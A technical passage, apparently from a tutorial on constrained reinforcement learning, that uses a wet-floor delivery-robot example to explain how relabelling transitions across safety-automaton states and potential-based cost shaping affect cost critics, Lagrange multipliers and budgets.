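- **Two-step target.** The agent adds up the costs of both recorded steps. The second step is now a wet crossing, so the target is 1.

With a deterministic policy, the agent can cut off the target just before the first recorded action that the policy would not take in the copy's state, and use the critic's estimate from there. In the example, it would cut off the target at the fork and get the correct value of 0.

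On-policy methods such as PPO and CPO, the algorithm from *Constrained Policy Optimization*, have a related problem because they average over actions drawn from the current policy. If that policy is the constrained optimum, a wet robot takes the carpet half the time, so its expected reward at the fork is 7.5 and its risk is 0.5. Relabelled dry trips give estimates of 10 and 1 instead, because a dry robot always takes the carpet.

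The standard correction weights each sample by the action's probability in the copy's state, divided by its probability in the real state. Here the weight is 0.5/1 for the carpet, and the corrected reward is 5. This is still wrong, because the data contain no dry trips over the mat to represent the other half of the wet robot's choices. If a dry robot took the mat 0.7% of the time, as under the soft policy described earlier, the correction would be right on average. But each such trip would have a weight of about 75, so the estimate would be very noisy.

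These methods also average over the product states that the policy visits. CPO uses such an average to predict how a policy change will affect the cost. If wet robots take the carpet 10 percentage points more often, the true violation rate rises by 0.02, because only a fifth of the robots at the fork are wet. From a batch with equal numbers of dry and wet copies, CPO predicts a rise of 0.05, so it may reject a change that the budget allows.

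The remedy is to use relabelled transitions only to train an off-policy cost critic, and to update the policy on real product states. PPO can then compute the cost advantage of an action as Q_c(s, q, a) minus the average of Q_c over the policy's actions in (s, q).

There is little published evidence on combining relabelling with policy-gradient methods. Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), relabel transitions for Q-learning in grid worlds, but they report no relabelling for the continuous environment where they use PPO. Aronis and colleagues leave for future work whether relabelling still greatly reduces the experience needed when used with policy-gradient methods.

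### A multiplier set from relabelled data

When setting the multiplier λ, averaging the critic's estimates over relabelled data is a less obvious mistake than counting relabelled violations, which the previous section covered. Suppose the critic correctly estimates the policy's risk at the fork as 0 with dry wheels and x₁ with wet wheels, where x₁ is the probability that a wet robot takes the carpet. The agent averages these estimates over a training batch and compares the result with the budget of 0.1. But relabelling has put equal numbers of dry and wet robots in the batch, while only a fifth of real robots arrive wet.

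| | Real deliveries | Relabelled batch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wet robots at the fork | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Measured cost at the constrained optimum (x₁ = 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Value of x₁ at which the measured cost equals the budget | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| True violation rate at that x₁ | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Expected reward at that x₁ | 9.5 | 9.2 |

At the constrained optimum, the cost in the batch is 0.25, so the agent raises λ until a wet robot takes the carpet only 20% of the time on average. The reward is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5) = 9.2, and the robot leaves 60% of its budget unused.

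This bias can also make the policy unsafe. If a larger puddle made the robot wet in 80% of deliveries, the equal weighting would still lead to x₁ = 0.2, and the true violation rate would be 0.16. In general, the true rate settles at d · p/w, where p is the real share of wet robots and w is their share in the batch. A better critic or a larger batch does not change this ratio. The problem is visible when the multiplier stops changing but the violation rate in real deliveries stays well above or below the budget.

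The agent should therefore set λ from real episodes, or from the critic's estimate at the real starting state, (start, q0). That estimate averages Q_c over the policy's choice of first action and already includes the 0.2 chance of getting wet. Relabelling can make the estimate more accurate, but the agent should still check it against the real violation rate.

### Wrong labels

A wrong label affects every relabelled copy of a transition, so it can mislead the critic even when it makes no difference to the real automaton. Suppose the robot's sensor always detects carpet under wet wheels but misses it in 40% of dry crossings. The missed labels are harmless in real deliveries because a dry robot stays in q0 with or without the event. An ordinary critic learns the correct risk of 1 from 100 wet crossings. Relabelling adds 800 dry crossings, 320 of which appear to show a wet robot crossing safely,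 and the estimate falls to 580/900, or 0.64.

Labels that depend on unrecorded history are harder to notice. A programmer might report "carpet" only when the wheels are wet, since the event doesn't matter otherwise. The automaton is then correct in every real delivery, so testing on real episodes reveals no fault. But none of the 800 dry crossings contains a carpet event, so relabelling turns them all into safe wet crossings, and the estimated risk drops to 100/900, or 0.11.

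The labelling function should therefore use only the current transition, and the automaton should hold all memory of earlier ones. The designer can test this by running the function on stored transitions in a shuffled order. If a label changes, it depends on something outside the transition. The designer should also check some labels by hand, including those that had no effect on the real automaton. If the agent has kept the raw observations, it can relabel the old data later to correct mistakes.

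### Choosing which automaton states to relabel

Full relabelling takes up to 21 updates per step for the 22-state bomb rule. The Seaquest deadline rule has 31 states according to the main text of Goodall and Belardinelli's paper, and 32 according to its appendix. They do not relabel in Seaquest, but if they did, an episode of 27,000 steps with 30 live states would produce 810,000 transitions. A million-transition replay buffer that stored every copy would hold little more than one episode. It is better to store each transition once, with its label, and make the copies when the agent draws it for training.

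If three rules have 21 live states each, they have 9,261 joint live states, but many of these may be unreachable. Aronis and colleagues tested pairs of tasks in which an agent must press two buttons in the order A, B, B for one reward and B, A, A for another. Some joint states would require the last button pressed to have been both A and B, so an agent that constructs only reachable states leaves them out.

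The table shows the number of non-terminal joint states and the average running time for 50,000 steps. The first column describes what happens after the agent completes each sequence.

| First sequence / second sequence | All joint states | Reachable | Time without relabelling | Time with relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends / episode ends | 9 | 5 | 0.5 min | 0.8 min |
| No further reward / no further reward | 16 | 10 | 0.6 min | 1.2 min |
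| Episode ends / can repeat | 9 | 5 | 2.0 min | 4.3 min |
| No further reward / can repeat | 12 | 8 | 1.0 min | 4.6 min |
| Can repeat / can repeat | 9 | 5 | 3.0 min | 7.5 min |

Even after pruning, relabelling made the runs take 1.6 to 4.6 times as long. These times include regular evaluations, which involve no relabelling, so the slowdown in training alone was larger.

When safety rules share one budget, the number of joint states can be reduced further, because once the agent has broken any rule, the states of the others no longer affect the cost. The 3-state wet-floor rule and a 22-state rule with one violation state have 66 joint states, but 43 are enough (2 × 21 live states plus a single violation state).

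If too many states remain, the agent can relabel a random subset. With 21 live states, the real transition plus four random copies take five updates per step, and each entry keeps the correct expected target. The agent must choose the copies before it observes the outcome. Keeping only copies that end in a violation, because these are rare, would bias the estimates. If the robot misses the carpet in 30% of attempts, for example, the wet robot's estimated risk would rise from 0.7 to 1. The agent can safely favour automaton states with little real data for the current environment state and action, because that choice does not depend on the outcome.

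### Counters and stacks

Machines with counters or stacks can have far too many states for full relabelling. Two counters with 201 possible values each, like the earlier parcel counter, have 40,401 combinations, and full relabelling needs an update for each combination in every machine state. Bester and colleagues suggest looping only over combinations that the agent has already encountered.

Their pseudocode for the full loop starts at 1, although the counters start at 0. The loop has to include 0 for the rule against dropping off more parcels than the robot has picked up, because a drop-off breaks that rule only when the count is 0.

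Varricchione and colleagues use a stack, a memory in which the machine can add or remove symbols only at the top. This allows rules such as "leave the building by exactly the route you came in". With four directions and routes of up to 20 steps, there are about 1.5 trillion possible stacks. Their relabelling method, CpRM, loops only over stacks that have occurred during training, but it still learned the retracing task only in a 5×5 maze. In 10×10 and 20×20 mazes, the updates took so long that the episodes hit their time limit. In a delivery task with fewer distinct stacks, CpRM learned fastest of the methods they compared.

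If relabelling uses only the automaton states seen so far, the critic gets no relabelled examples for a dangerous state the agent has never been in. Storing transitions with their labels reduces this problem, because the agent can relabel all its old data as soon as it encounters a new state.

Varricchione and colleagues also train policies that read only the top few symbols of the stack. A policy that reads one symbol can see only five possible values, the four directions and an empty stack. A Q-learning agent with this limited view and no relabelling solved all three mazes.

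They prove that a short view loses nothing if all stacks with the same top symbols have the same value and the same best actions in each environment and machine state. This condition is stricter than necessary, because it is enough for the stacks to share a best action. In the maze, for example, a longer stack means a longer way back and so a lower discounted value, but the best next step is the same.

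If the critic also reads only the top symbol, several stacks share one table entry, although they may lead to different risks. If relabelling then gives every known stack equal weight, the entry becomes an average that does not match how often the stacks occur, just as equal numbers of dry and wet robots distorted the multiplier. A critic that reads the whole stack avoids this error, even if the policy reads only the top symbol.

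## Building a cost potential from distance to violation

Relabelling gives the critic more examples of violations, but the cost still appears only on the step that breaks the rule. Suppose a puddle in a large building lies 200 steps before the carpet, and the critic makes its one-step updates in the order of travel. Each wet trip passes the estimate back one step, so the robot makes about 200 trips before the entry for driving into the puddle changes. Shaping moves part of the cost to earlier steps, such as the one where the robot drives into the puddle.

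To do this, the designer gives each product state a potential Φ(s, q), a number that is larger when a violation is nearer. The agent then replaces the cost c of each step with the shaped cost:

c′ = c + γΦ(s′, q′) − Φ(s, q)

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced this form for rewards in 1999. Quint and colleagues apply it to costs, adding cost when the agent moves towards a violation and subtracting cost when it backs away.

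### Half the cost at the puddle

In the wet-floor example, γ is 1. Let Φ be 0 in the dry state q0, 0.5 in the wet state q1, and 0 once the episode has ended. The shaped costs of three deliveries are then:

| Route | First step | Second step | Last step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle, fork, carpet | 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 |
| Puddle, fork, mat | 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
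| Bare floor, fork, carpet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shaped cost is 0.5 for getting wet, −0.5 for drying, and a further 0.5 for a violation. The totals equal the original costs in this example, but whether shaping preserves the constrained optimum in general depends on further conditions.

The last step includes a refund of 0.5 on both the carpet and the mat, because both routes end the episode and the potential is then 0. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that, when shaping rewards, all terminal states must have the same potential, so shaping cannot distinguish a good ending from a bad one. The same limitation applies to the robot's costs, where only the original cost of 1 distinguishes the two endings.

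With shaping, the critic can start learning before any violation happens. Suppose every entry starts at 0 and a wet robot takes the mat once. With a learning rate of 0.1, the mat's entry falls to −0.05 while the carpet's stays at 0, so the mat already looks safer. Under the original cost, both entries would still be 0.

In a table, shaping is equivalent to keeping the original cost and starting each entry at Φ(s, q) instead of 0, because adding Φ(s, q) to every shaped entry cancels the potentials out of the update. The shaped critic therefore starts with a risk estimate of 0.5 for every action of a wet robot, and the trip over the mat lowers the estimate for one of them. An undiscounted critic has to start at 0 to avoid getting stuck at a wrong value in safe loops, so shaping can bring that problem back wherever the robot can drive in circles with wet wheels.

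Quint and colleagues also multiply the shaping term by a factor β. At β = 2, the robot would incur the full cost of 1 when it gets wet and no further cost when it drives onto the carpet. At β = 3, it would incur 1.5 at the puddle and −0.5 for the violation on the carpet. The total is 1 in both cases, but a critic trained on few complete trips could at first learn that driving onto the carpet reduces the cost.

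### Counting transitions to violation

The simplest potential uses only the automaton's graph. Let D(q) be the smallest number of transitions from q to a violation state, and let D_max be the largest finite value of D. Then

Φ(q) = 1 − D(q)/D_max

for live states that can reach violation, and Φ(q) = 0 for those that cannot. In the wet-floor automaton, D(q0) = 2 and D(q1) = 1, which gives the potentials 0 and 0.5 used above. A breadth-first search finds all the distances in one pass, before the agent has taken a single step.

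Graph distance to success is an established potential for tasks. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, mention their earlier potential based on the minimum number of transitions to an accepting state. *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) also uses the shortest distance to the goal state. Its shaped reward is negative for moving away from the goal, slightly less negative for staying in place and zero for moving closer.

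The search may find a short path that the environment does not allow. Suppose the designer adds an event, "water and carpet", for soaked carpet that takes the automaton straight from q0 to q2. Then D(q0) = 1, the same as D(q1), so the potential no longer distinguishes dry from wet, even if the building has no soaked carpet. The designer should remove impossible events before computing distances.

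If the labels are unreliable, the agent may not know which state the automaton is in. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) therefore weights each state's potential by the agent's belief that the machine is in that state. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses the same expected potential. A robot that is 70% sure its wheels are wet would have a potential of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. If it had been sure they were dry one step earlier, its cost for the suspected puddle would be 0.35.

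### Value iteration with the worst next event

Camacho and colleagues compute a potential by treating the reward machine as a small MDP in which the agent can choose the next event. Value iteration then gives the best discounted reward available from each machine state. In their example, the office robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering coffee, and the discount is 0.9. The value is 0.9 before the robot has the coffee and 1 afterwards.

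The corresponding calculation for a cost is

v(q) ← max over events σ of [ c(q, σ) + γ′ · v(δ(q, σ)) ]

where c(q, σ) is 1 if σ takes the automaton into violation and 0 otherwise. The values start at 0 and stay there in violation states. The discount γ′ belongs to this calculation alone and can differ from the critic's γ. When v stops changing, the designer sets Φ(q) = v(q).

For tasks, the maximum selects the event the agent would want. For costs, it selects the worst event, and this is deliberate. An agent that could choose events to minimise its cost would choose "mat" in q1 and "no event" in q0. Every value would then be 0, as in any automaton where some sequence of events avoids violation forever. With the worst event, the wet-floor values settle after two sweeps:

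1. In q1, "carpet" costs 1, so v(q1) = 1.
2. In q0, the worst event is "water", which leads to q1, so v(q0) = γ′.

With γ′ = 0.5, the potentials are 0.5 and 1, so getting wet again costs 0.5.

Camacho and colleagues set Φ = −v, but copying that minus sign would lower the delivery robot's cost when it gets wet. Goodall and Belardinelli use +v for their cost, with γ′ smaller than γ. They describe the resulting values as higher nearer to violation, which a calculation using the best next event could not produce.

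When entering violation has a single cost of 1, value iteration gives each state the value γ′^(D(q) − 1), which adds no information to graph distance and only changes the spacing between values. A small γ′ concentrates the warning near the violation, and a γ′ close to 1 spreads it out. At γ′ = 1, every state that can reach violation has the value 1, and the warning disappears. Value iteration is more useful when violations have different costs. If one rule protects a carpet and another protects a person, a state one event away from injuring the person can have a much higher potential than q1.

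### Learning the time to violation

Both automaton-based potentials ignore how the robot behaves. A careful robot and a reckless one have the same potential in q1, although the reckless one is far more likely to ruin the carpet. Quint and colleagues instead estimate the time to violation from the agent's own episodes:

Φ(q) = (1/2)^(expected steps from q to violation / baseline)

They set the baseline to the episode length divided by the cost limit. With 1,000-step episodes and their Safety Gym limit of 25, the baseline is 40 steps, which is the average gap between violations for an agent that just reaches the limit. The potential is 0.84 when the next violation is 10 steps away on average, 0.5 at 40 steps and 0.25 at 80 steps. At γ = 1, moving from a state where the next violation is expected in 80 steps to one where it is expected in 40 adds 0.25 to the cost, and moving back subtracts the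 same amount.

The formula suits rules that the agent breaks repeatedly, since another violation then usually follows, but it suits a safety automaton less well. At the constrained optimum, half of the robot's wet deliveries end at the mat without a violation. If the time to violation counts as infinite in those deliveries, its average is also infinite, so Φ(q1) is 0 and the robot gets no warning in the only state where it is at risk.

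One remedy is to apply the power to each episode before averaging, with a value of 0 for every episode that ends without a violation. The robot's baseline is 3/0.1 = 30 steps, because a delivery takes three steps and the budget is 0.1. Averaged over visits, the potential is then about 0.48 in q1 and 0.04 in q0. This version estimates the discounted cost of a violation, with a discount of (1/2)^(1/30), or 0.977, per step. It is in effect a rough cost critic whose only input is the automaton state. It can learn quickly because it estimates only one number per automaton state, and the full critic can use those numbers while it is still learning the details.

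A learned potential also cannot be estimated until the agent has broken the rule and there are times to violation to average, whereas the graph-based potentials are available from the first step. If the agent becomes careful enough to stop breaking the rule, the estimated potential falls towards 0. Quint and colleagues regard shaping as unnecessary in safe states, but when the potential is small, drying the wheels lowers the shaped cost only slightly.

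They update the estimate only between episodes to keep it constant within each one. An agent that trains on stored transitions should therefore save the original cost and both automaton states, and calculate the shaped cost when it draws the transition. This also works with relabelling, where each copy needs the potentials of its own automaton states. A dry crossing relabelled for wet wheels has a shaped cost of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as a real wet crossing.

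### Counting the steps back to the start

Another potential comes from a method for tasks that repeat forever. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, reward an agent for progress along paths through the automaton that reach an accepting state, and then along cycles that return to one. Each new transition on a path with |c| transitions earns 1/|c|. In their example, an agent must visit red, green and yellow regions, and it has so far reached red and then green. The method compares three paths:

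- Visiting all three regions at once takes one transition, which the agent has not made, so this path gives 0.
- Visiting red, then green and yellow together, takes two transitions. The agent has made one of them, for a reward of 1/2.
- Visiting red, green and yellow in turn takes three transitions. The agent has made two of them, for a total of 2/3.

The method picks the last path because its total is highest, then assigns the rewards to the earlier steps. The reward depends on which transitions the agent has already made and on which path later turns out best, so it is not a potential. The policy therefore has to observe a record of past transitions as well as the product state.

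Goodall and Belardinelli adapt the idea to safety rules by turning it into a potential:

Φ(q) = length of the shortest path from q back to the starting state

Φ is infinite in violation states because no path leads out of them. For the wet-floor rule, Φ(q0) = 0 and Φ(q1) = 1, since the mat brings the automaton back to q0 in one transition. Multiplying these values by 0.5 gives the numbers in the table of deliveries. In code, the infinite value needs a finite replacement, because otherwise the shaped cost of a violation would be infinite and the agent would have to subtract infinity from infinity on later steps.

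This potential measures how much the agent still has to do to return the automaton to its starting state, which may differ from how close the agent is to a violation. Suppose a hospital robot must never enter the kitchen after visiting an infectious ward, even after being cleaned. Once it visits a ward, the automaton has no path back to its starting state, so the potential is infinite even though the robot hasn't broken the rule. The graph distance to violation is still 1, which is a sensible warning.

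In Goodall and Belardinelli's 22-state bomb rule, by contrast, the path back is useful because it shortens when the agent enters the required kind of cell. The agent therefore gets a refund before it has completed its two steps there. Graph distance to violation gives no such refund, because it only measures how soon time could run out.

### When the automaton's distance is informative

A rule of the form "never enter this state" has a two-state automaton with only one live state. Any potential that depends only on the automaton state is therefore constant until the violation, so it cannot be used to distinguish a safe action from a dangerous one. Many standard tests have two-state automata, including MediaStreaming, both bridge-crossing tasks, Pacman and the Safety Gym tasks in Goodall and Belardinelli's experiments.

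Deadline rules are at the other extreme. The automaton for the robot's ten-step mat deadline has one dry state, ten countdown states and a violation state. The potentials for this rule and the wet-floor rule are:

| Potential | Wet-floor rule, dry | Wet-floor rule, wet | Deadline rule, dry | Ten steps left | One step left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph distance | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Value iteration, γ′ = 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 1 |
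| Path back to the start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With graph distance, each step of delay adds 1/11, or about 0.09, to the cost, and reaching the mat subtracts everything added since the puddle. A 30-step deadline, as in Seaquest, works the same way, with 1/31 per step. The path back to the start has the same length throughout the countdown, so using that length instead adds cost for getting wet but not for delay.

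The same kind of countdown can be uninformative when it measures distance to success instead of violation. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives* (2022) considers a task in which an agent must reach a region within four steps. Every countdown state is one transition away from success, so shaping by distance to success gives a reward of 0 in all of them. The distance to failure falls from four to one, but it does not indicate which way the region lies.

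The wet-floor rule falls between these extremes. Its potential rises to 0.5 at the puddle and stays there until the robot dries its wheels or reaches the carpet, whether the carpet is 1 metre away or 100. The designer can account for this distance by letting the potential depend on the environment state too. For a wet robot, Φ could be 0.5 at 5 metres or more from the carpet and rise evenly to 1 at its edge. Driving from 5 metres to 3 would then incur a cost of 0.2. For a dry robot, which may cross the carpet, Φ would stay at 0 everywhere. A potential over environment states alone could not distinguish a wet robot from a dry one.

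Several methods for tasks include physical distance in a similar way. The study of symbolic automata adds a term for the agent's distance to the goal region. A variant from Shah and colleagues rewards the change in a measure of how close the agent is to making the next transition. *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) puts features such as "the distance to this object has decreased" into the machine itself. Quint and colleagues' proximity rule, which sorts hazard readings into ten bands, suggests a way to do the same in safety automata. If the labelling function reported "near carpet" and the automaton had separate states for wet-and-far and wet-and-near, graph distance alone would give one warning at the puddle and another near the carpet.

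Straight-line distance can mislead. A wet robot in a corridor may pass half a metre from carpet on the other side of a wall. The potential would add cost as the robot approached the carpet and remove that cost as it moved away, although the robot's risk never changed. Travel distance avoids this error but requires a map.

### Giving the policy the distance as an input

An agent can also use distance to violation without changing the cost. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, train a network to predict how many steps remain before the agent reaches an unsafe state, and give the policy this prediction as an extra input. The prediction is a probability distribution over numbers of steps, up to a fixed horizon much shorter than the episode.

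At the end of each episode, the agent labels every visited state with the number of actions it then took before reaching an unsafe state. If the episode contained no unsafe state, each state's label is the full horizon, which avoids the infinite averages that arise with Quint and colleagues' formula. The network trains on data from many past policies as well as the current one, although for on-policy algorithms the agent discards the oldest data.

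Mani and colleagues motivate the method with a grid world in which an agent must cross an island without entering the water. They gave one of two agents the true distance to the nearest water cell. The agent without the distance learned low values for almost every state after its early failures and ended up moving back and forth near the start. The informed agent learned low values beside the water and high values further away, and kept exploring until it found the goal. This shows the benefit of a perfect distance, which a learned prediction can only approximate.

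A policy that receives the whole distribution can also distinguish between cases with the same expected time to violation. For example, a violation that is certain to happen in 40 steps has the same expected time as one that is equally likely to happen in 10 steps or in 70. Quint and colleagues' formula gives both cases the same potential, even though the second may call for action now.

For a history-dependent rule, the network would need the automaton state as an input, just as the cost critic does.

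Using the predicted distance as an extra input leaves the costs and the budget unchanged, and the policy can learn to ignore the input if the prediction is poor. But the input adds no cost at the puddle, so the critic still has to learn from violations what a short predicted distance means. Shaping gives the critic this information directly, but it can distort the costs if the designer handles the potential wrongly. An agent can use both, taking the potential from the automaton's graph until it has seen enough violations to train the predictor.

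## Checking that shaped costs keep the same constrained optimum

Shaping should speed up learning without changing what the agent learns to do. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding a potential-based term to a reward never changes which policies are optimal, but their theorem covers a single objective. A budget adds another condition, because shaping changes the total cost that the agent compares with a fixed limit.

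### What shaping adds to an episode

Let z₀, z₁, …, z_T be the product states of an episode with T steps. The shaped costs add up to

Σ γᵗ · [ cₜ + γΦ(zₜ₊₁) − Φ(zₜ) ]

Each step adds the potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts the same amount again. Only the first and last potentials remain:

shaped total = true total − Φ(z₀) + γᵀΦ(z_T)

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives this sum for rewards and compares it to potential energy in physics, where the energy needed to move between two points does not depend on the path. Similarly, the shaping terms of two episodes add up to the same total if the episodes have the same start, end and length.

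Averaged over the episodes of a policy π, the shaped cost is

J′_c(π) = J_c(π) − E[Φ(z₀)] + E[γᵀΦ(z_T)]

The start term is the same for every policy, since the policy does not choose where episodes begin. If the end term is zero, then

J_c(π) ≤ d exactly when J′_c(π) ≤ d − E[Φ(z₀)]

The same policies therefore meet the budget before and after shaping, as long as the designer lowers the budget by the average start potential. Shaping the cost does not change the reward, so the constrained optimum is also the same. The multiplier stays the same too, because each policy exceeds its budget by the same amount as before. For the delivery robot, λ is still 5 at the optimum.

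A single objective doesn't need the budget correction, because adding the same constant to every policy's total doesn't change which total is largest. The same is true of the reward in a constrained problem. In *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Berducci and Grosu (2022) shape only the reward, leave the costs and limits unchanged, and state that the optimal policy stays the same. They cite the 1999 theorem, which is about unconstrained problems, but the telescoping sum supports their claim if the end term vanishes. Every policy's reward then shifts by the same amount, so the policies within the budget keep the same ranking.

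Extra charges without matching refunds have no such guarantee. Suppose the designer charges 0.5 when the robot gets wet and refunds nothing when it dries. This adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to every policy's cost, which uses up the whole budget, and the robot earns 9 instead of 9.5. In a building with a choice of corridors, the extra charge would depend on the route, so no single change to the budget could correct it. Jenner and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the possible transitions, potential terms are the only additions that preserve the optimal policies in every environment.

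### The budget when episodes start near danger

With the graph-distance potential, the robot starts dry at Φ = 0 and its budget stays at 0.1. If it instead starts every delivery with wet wheels, at Φ = 0.5, the corrected budget is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. The negative budget is correct because a safe delivery over the mat now has a shaped cost of −0.5, so the limit still allows one violation in ten deliveries.

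If the designer keeps the budget at 0.1, the shaped constraint allows a true risk of 0.6. The robot takes the carpet in 60% of deliveries instead of 10%. Its reward rises from 5.5 to 8, and the logged cost equals the budget.

A dry start can also have a nonzero potential. The value-iteration potential with γ′ = 0.5 is 0.5 in the dry state and 1 in the wet state. The uncorrected budget would again allow a risk of 0.6. The ordinary robot's risk cannot exceed 0.2, so the constraint would have no effect and the robot would take the carpet every time.

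If the start state varies, the correction uses the average potential over start states. When the wheels are wet at the start of 30% of deliveries, the graph-distance potential averages 0.15, so the corrected budget is −0.05. The agent can avoid the correction by comparing the real violation rate with the original budget to set λ. It then uses the shaped cost only to train the critic.

The correction matters more when the budget is small. In Quint and colleagues' Safety Gym tests, the potential lies between 0 and 1 and the cost limit is 25, so with the shaping term at its ordinary scale, the correction is at most 1, or 4% of the limit. If the budget instead limits the probability of a single violation, the correction can be several times the budget.

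### Potentials at the end of an episode

The end term vanishes if every episode ends at a potential of zero. The term arises because no later step subtracts the potential added by the last step, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

We can see what goes wrong otherwise by giving the wet robot a third option at the fork. It can park without drying its wheels, for a reward of 7 and no violation, and parking ends the delivery with the automaton in the wet state. The table gives the totals for a delivery that went through the puddle.

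| Action at the fork | Reward | True cost | Shaped cost, end potential 0 | Shaped cost, potential kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mat | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Park | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

At the true optimum, the wet robot takes the carpet half the time and parks the other half. It earns 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7) = 9.7. If the code leaves the wet potential of 0.5 in place when the robot parks, parking counts as half a violation. The best policy under these distorted costs mixes the carpet with the mat and earns 9.5.

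The violation rate is 0.1 in both cases, so it does not reveal this error, and setting λ from real violations does not correct it. With the correct costs, λ settles at 3, where the carpet and parking both score 7. With the distorted costs, λ settles at 5, where the carpet and the mat both score 5 and parking scores 4.5, so the robot never parks.

A violation state can cause a similar error if its potential is still counted at the end of the episode. With a potential of 1, which seems natural for a number that rises towards danger, each violation would then have a total cost of 2. On the original floor, without parking, the robot would use only half its budget and earn 9.25. If potentials are never negative, a leftover end term can only make the agent too cautious, unlike a missing start correction, which makes it too bold.

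Müller and Kudenko also require a zero potential where a step limit cuts a training episode short. This is right for the episode's total and for a critic whose target stops at the cut-off. But some critics have targets that include an estimate for the next state, because the robot could have driven on. Shaping has already lowered that estimate by Φ, so the last step must include that state's usual potential to balance it. Using 0 instead would make a wet robot's target 0.5 too low.

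### Tasks that never end

If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the end term shrinks toward zero as the episode gets longer. At γ = 0.99, if the robot is still wet after 200 steps, the end term is 0.5 × 0.99^200 ≈ 0.067, which is two thirds of the budget. After 1,000 steps it is negligible.

Without discounting, the end term never fades. If the robot starts dry, gets wet and then waits at the fork forever, it never breaks the rule, yet its total shaped cost stays at 0.5. Eventual discounting has the same problem because its discount factor is 1 until a violation, so safe runs keep the whole end term.

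The designer can give the task a real end, such as a delivery or the end of a shift, or accept a discount that gives later violations less weight. Both are better than setting the potential to zero wherever the agent can stay safe forever. Under the wet-floor rule, the agent can stay safe forever by waiting with wet wheels, so setting the potential to zero there would remove the warning at the puddle.

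### The discount in the shaping term

The potentials cancel only if the shaping term uses the same discount as the cost total. A mismatch can easily occur here, because the reward usually has a discount such as 0.99 while a budget on violation probability needs an undiscounted cost. If a programmer uses the reward's γ in the shaping term and then adds up the costs without discounting, the result for an episode that ends at zero potential is

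shaped total = true total − Φ(z₀) − (1 − γ) · (sum of the potentials in between)

The last term subtracts cost for every step spent near danger. At γ = 0.99, each step with wet wheels adds 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.005 to the total, so 100 wet steps subtract 0.5, or half the cost of a violation. If the robot gets wet, drives for 100 steps and then ruins a carpet, its shaped total is about 0.5 instead of 1. If it drives for 200 steps first, the total is about 0.

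The error also rewards pointless behaviour. At λ = 5, each wet step is worth 0.025 points, so a robot can gain 2.5 points by driving in circles for 100 steps before it goes to the mat. This would not show up in the violation rate, since the robot breaks no rule while it circles.

The opposite mismatch, with γ = 1 in the shaping and 0.99 in the total, assigns too much cost to safe behaviour. If a robot gets wet on the first step and dries 100 steps later, the shaping adds 0.5 to its total cost but later subtracts only 0.5 × 0.366 = 0.18. With eventual discounting, the shaping term has to switch factors in the same way as the critic's target, multiplying the next state's potential by 1 when the next automaton state is live and by γ when it is a violation state.

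One test on recorded data can catch errors in how the code handles the end of an episode and the discount. In every episode, the shaped total plus the start potential must equal the true total. Checking only the average could miss errors, because those of opposite sign can cancel. If the code keeps the potential at the end, the parking episode fails because the sum is 0.5 and the true total is 0. With the mismatched discount, the episode with a violation after 100 wet steps fails because the sum is about 0.5 and the true total is 1.

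Even with a matching discount, shaping can send misleading signals early in training. Müller and Kudenko, building on earlier work by Grzes and Kudenko, note that when γ is below 1, a small rise in a positive potential produces a negative shaping term. The potential in the previous section rises from 0.5 at 5 metres from the carpet to 1 at its edge. With γ = 0.99, a wet robot 5 metres away gets a refund for any step that brings it less than about 5 centimetres closer. At 1 metre, the limit is about 9 centimetres. These refunds cancel over the episode and do not change the optimum, but a critic that has seen few complete episodes may learn that creeping towards the carpet is good. Using an undiscounted cost, with γ = 1 in the shaping, avoids the problem.

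### Filters, maxima and minima

A critic trained on the shaped cost learns Q_c(s, q, a) − Φ(s, q) instead of Q_c(s, q, a). Φ(s, q) is the same for all actions in a product state, so subtracting it does not change how the actions rank by cost. Choosing the safest action, choosing the action with the highest reward minus λ times cost, and computing PPO's advantages therefore all work as before.

A filter is different because it compares the critic's estimate with a fixed threshold. On the narrow strip beside the carpet, a wet robot slides onto the carpet in 30% of attempts. The shaped estimate for taking the strip is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so a filter with a threshold of 0.1 allows it. In the wet state, that filter would accept any true risk up to 0.6. The agent has to check instead whether the shaped estimate plus the potential Φ(s, q) is at most 0.1.

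Adding the potential back does not correct critics that take a maximum or minimum over time, because their backups don't sum the shaping terms, so the terms don't cancel. The finite-horizon critic of Goodall and Belardinelli takes the larger of the present cost and the estimate for later steps. The shaped costs are 0.5, 0 and 0.5 on the route from puddle to fork to carpet, and 0.5, 0 and −0.5 on the route from puddle to fork to mat. The maximum is 0.5 on both routes, so at the start the critic gives the same value to the route that ruins the carpet and the one that delivers safely.

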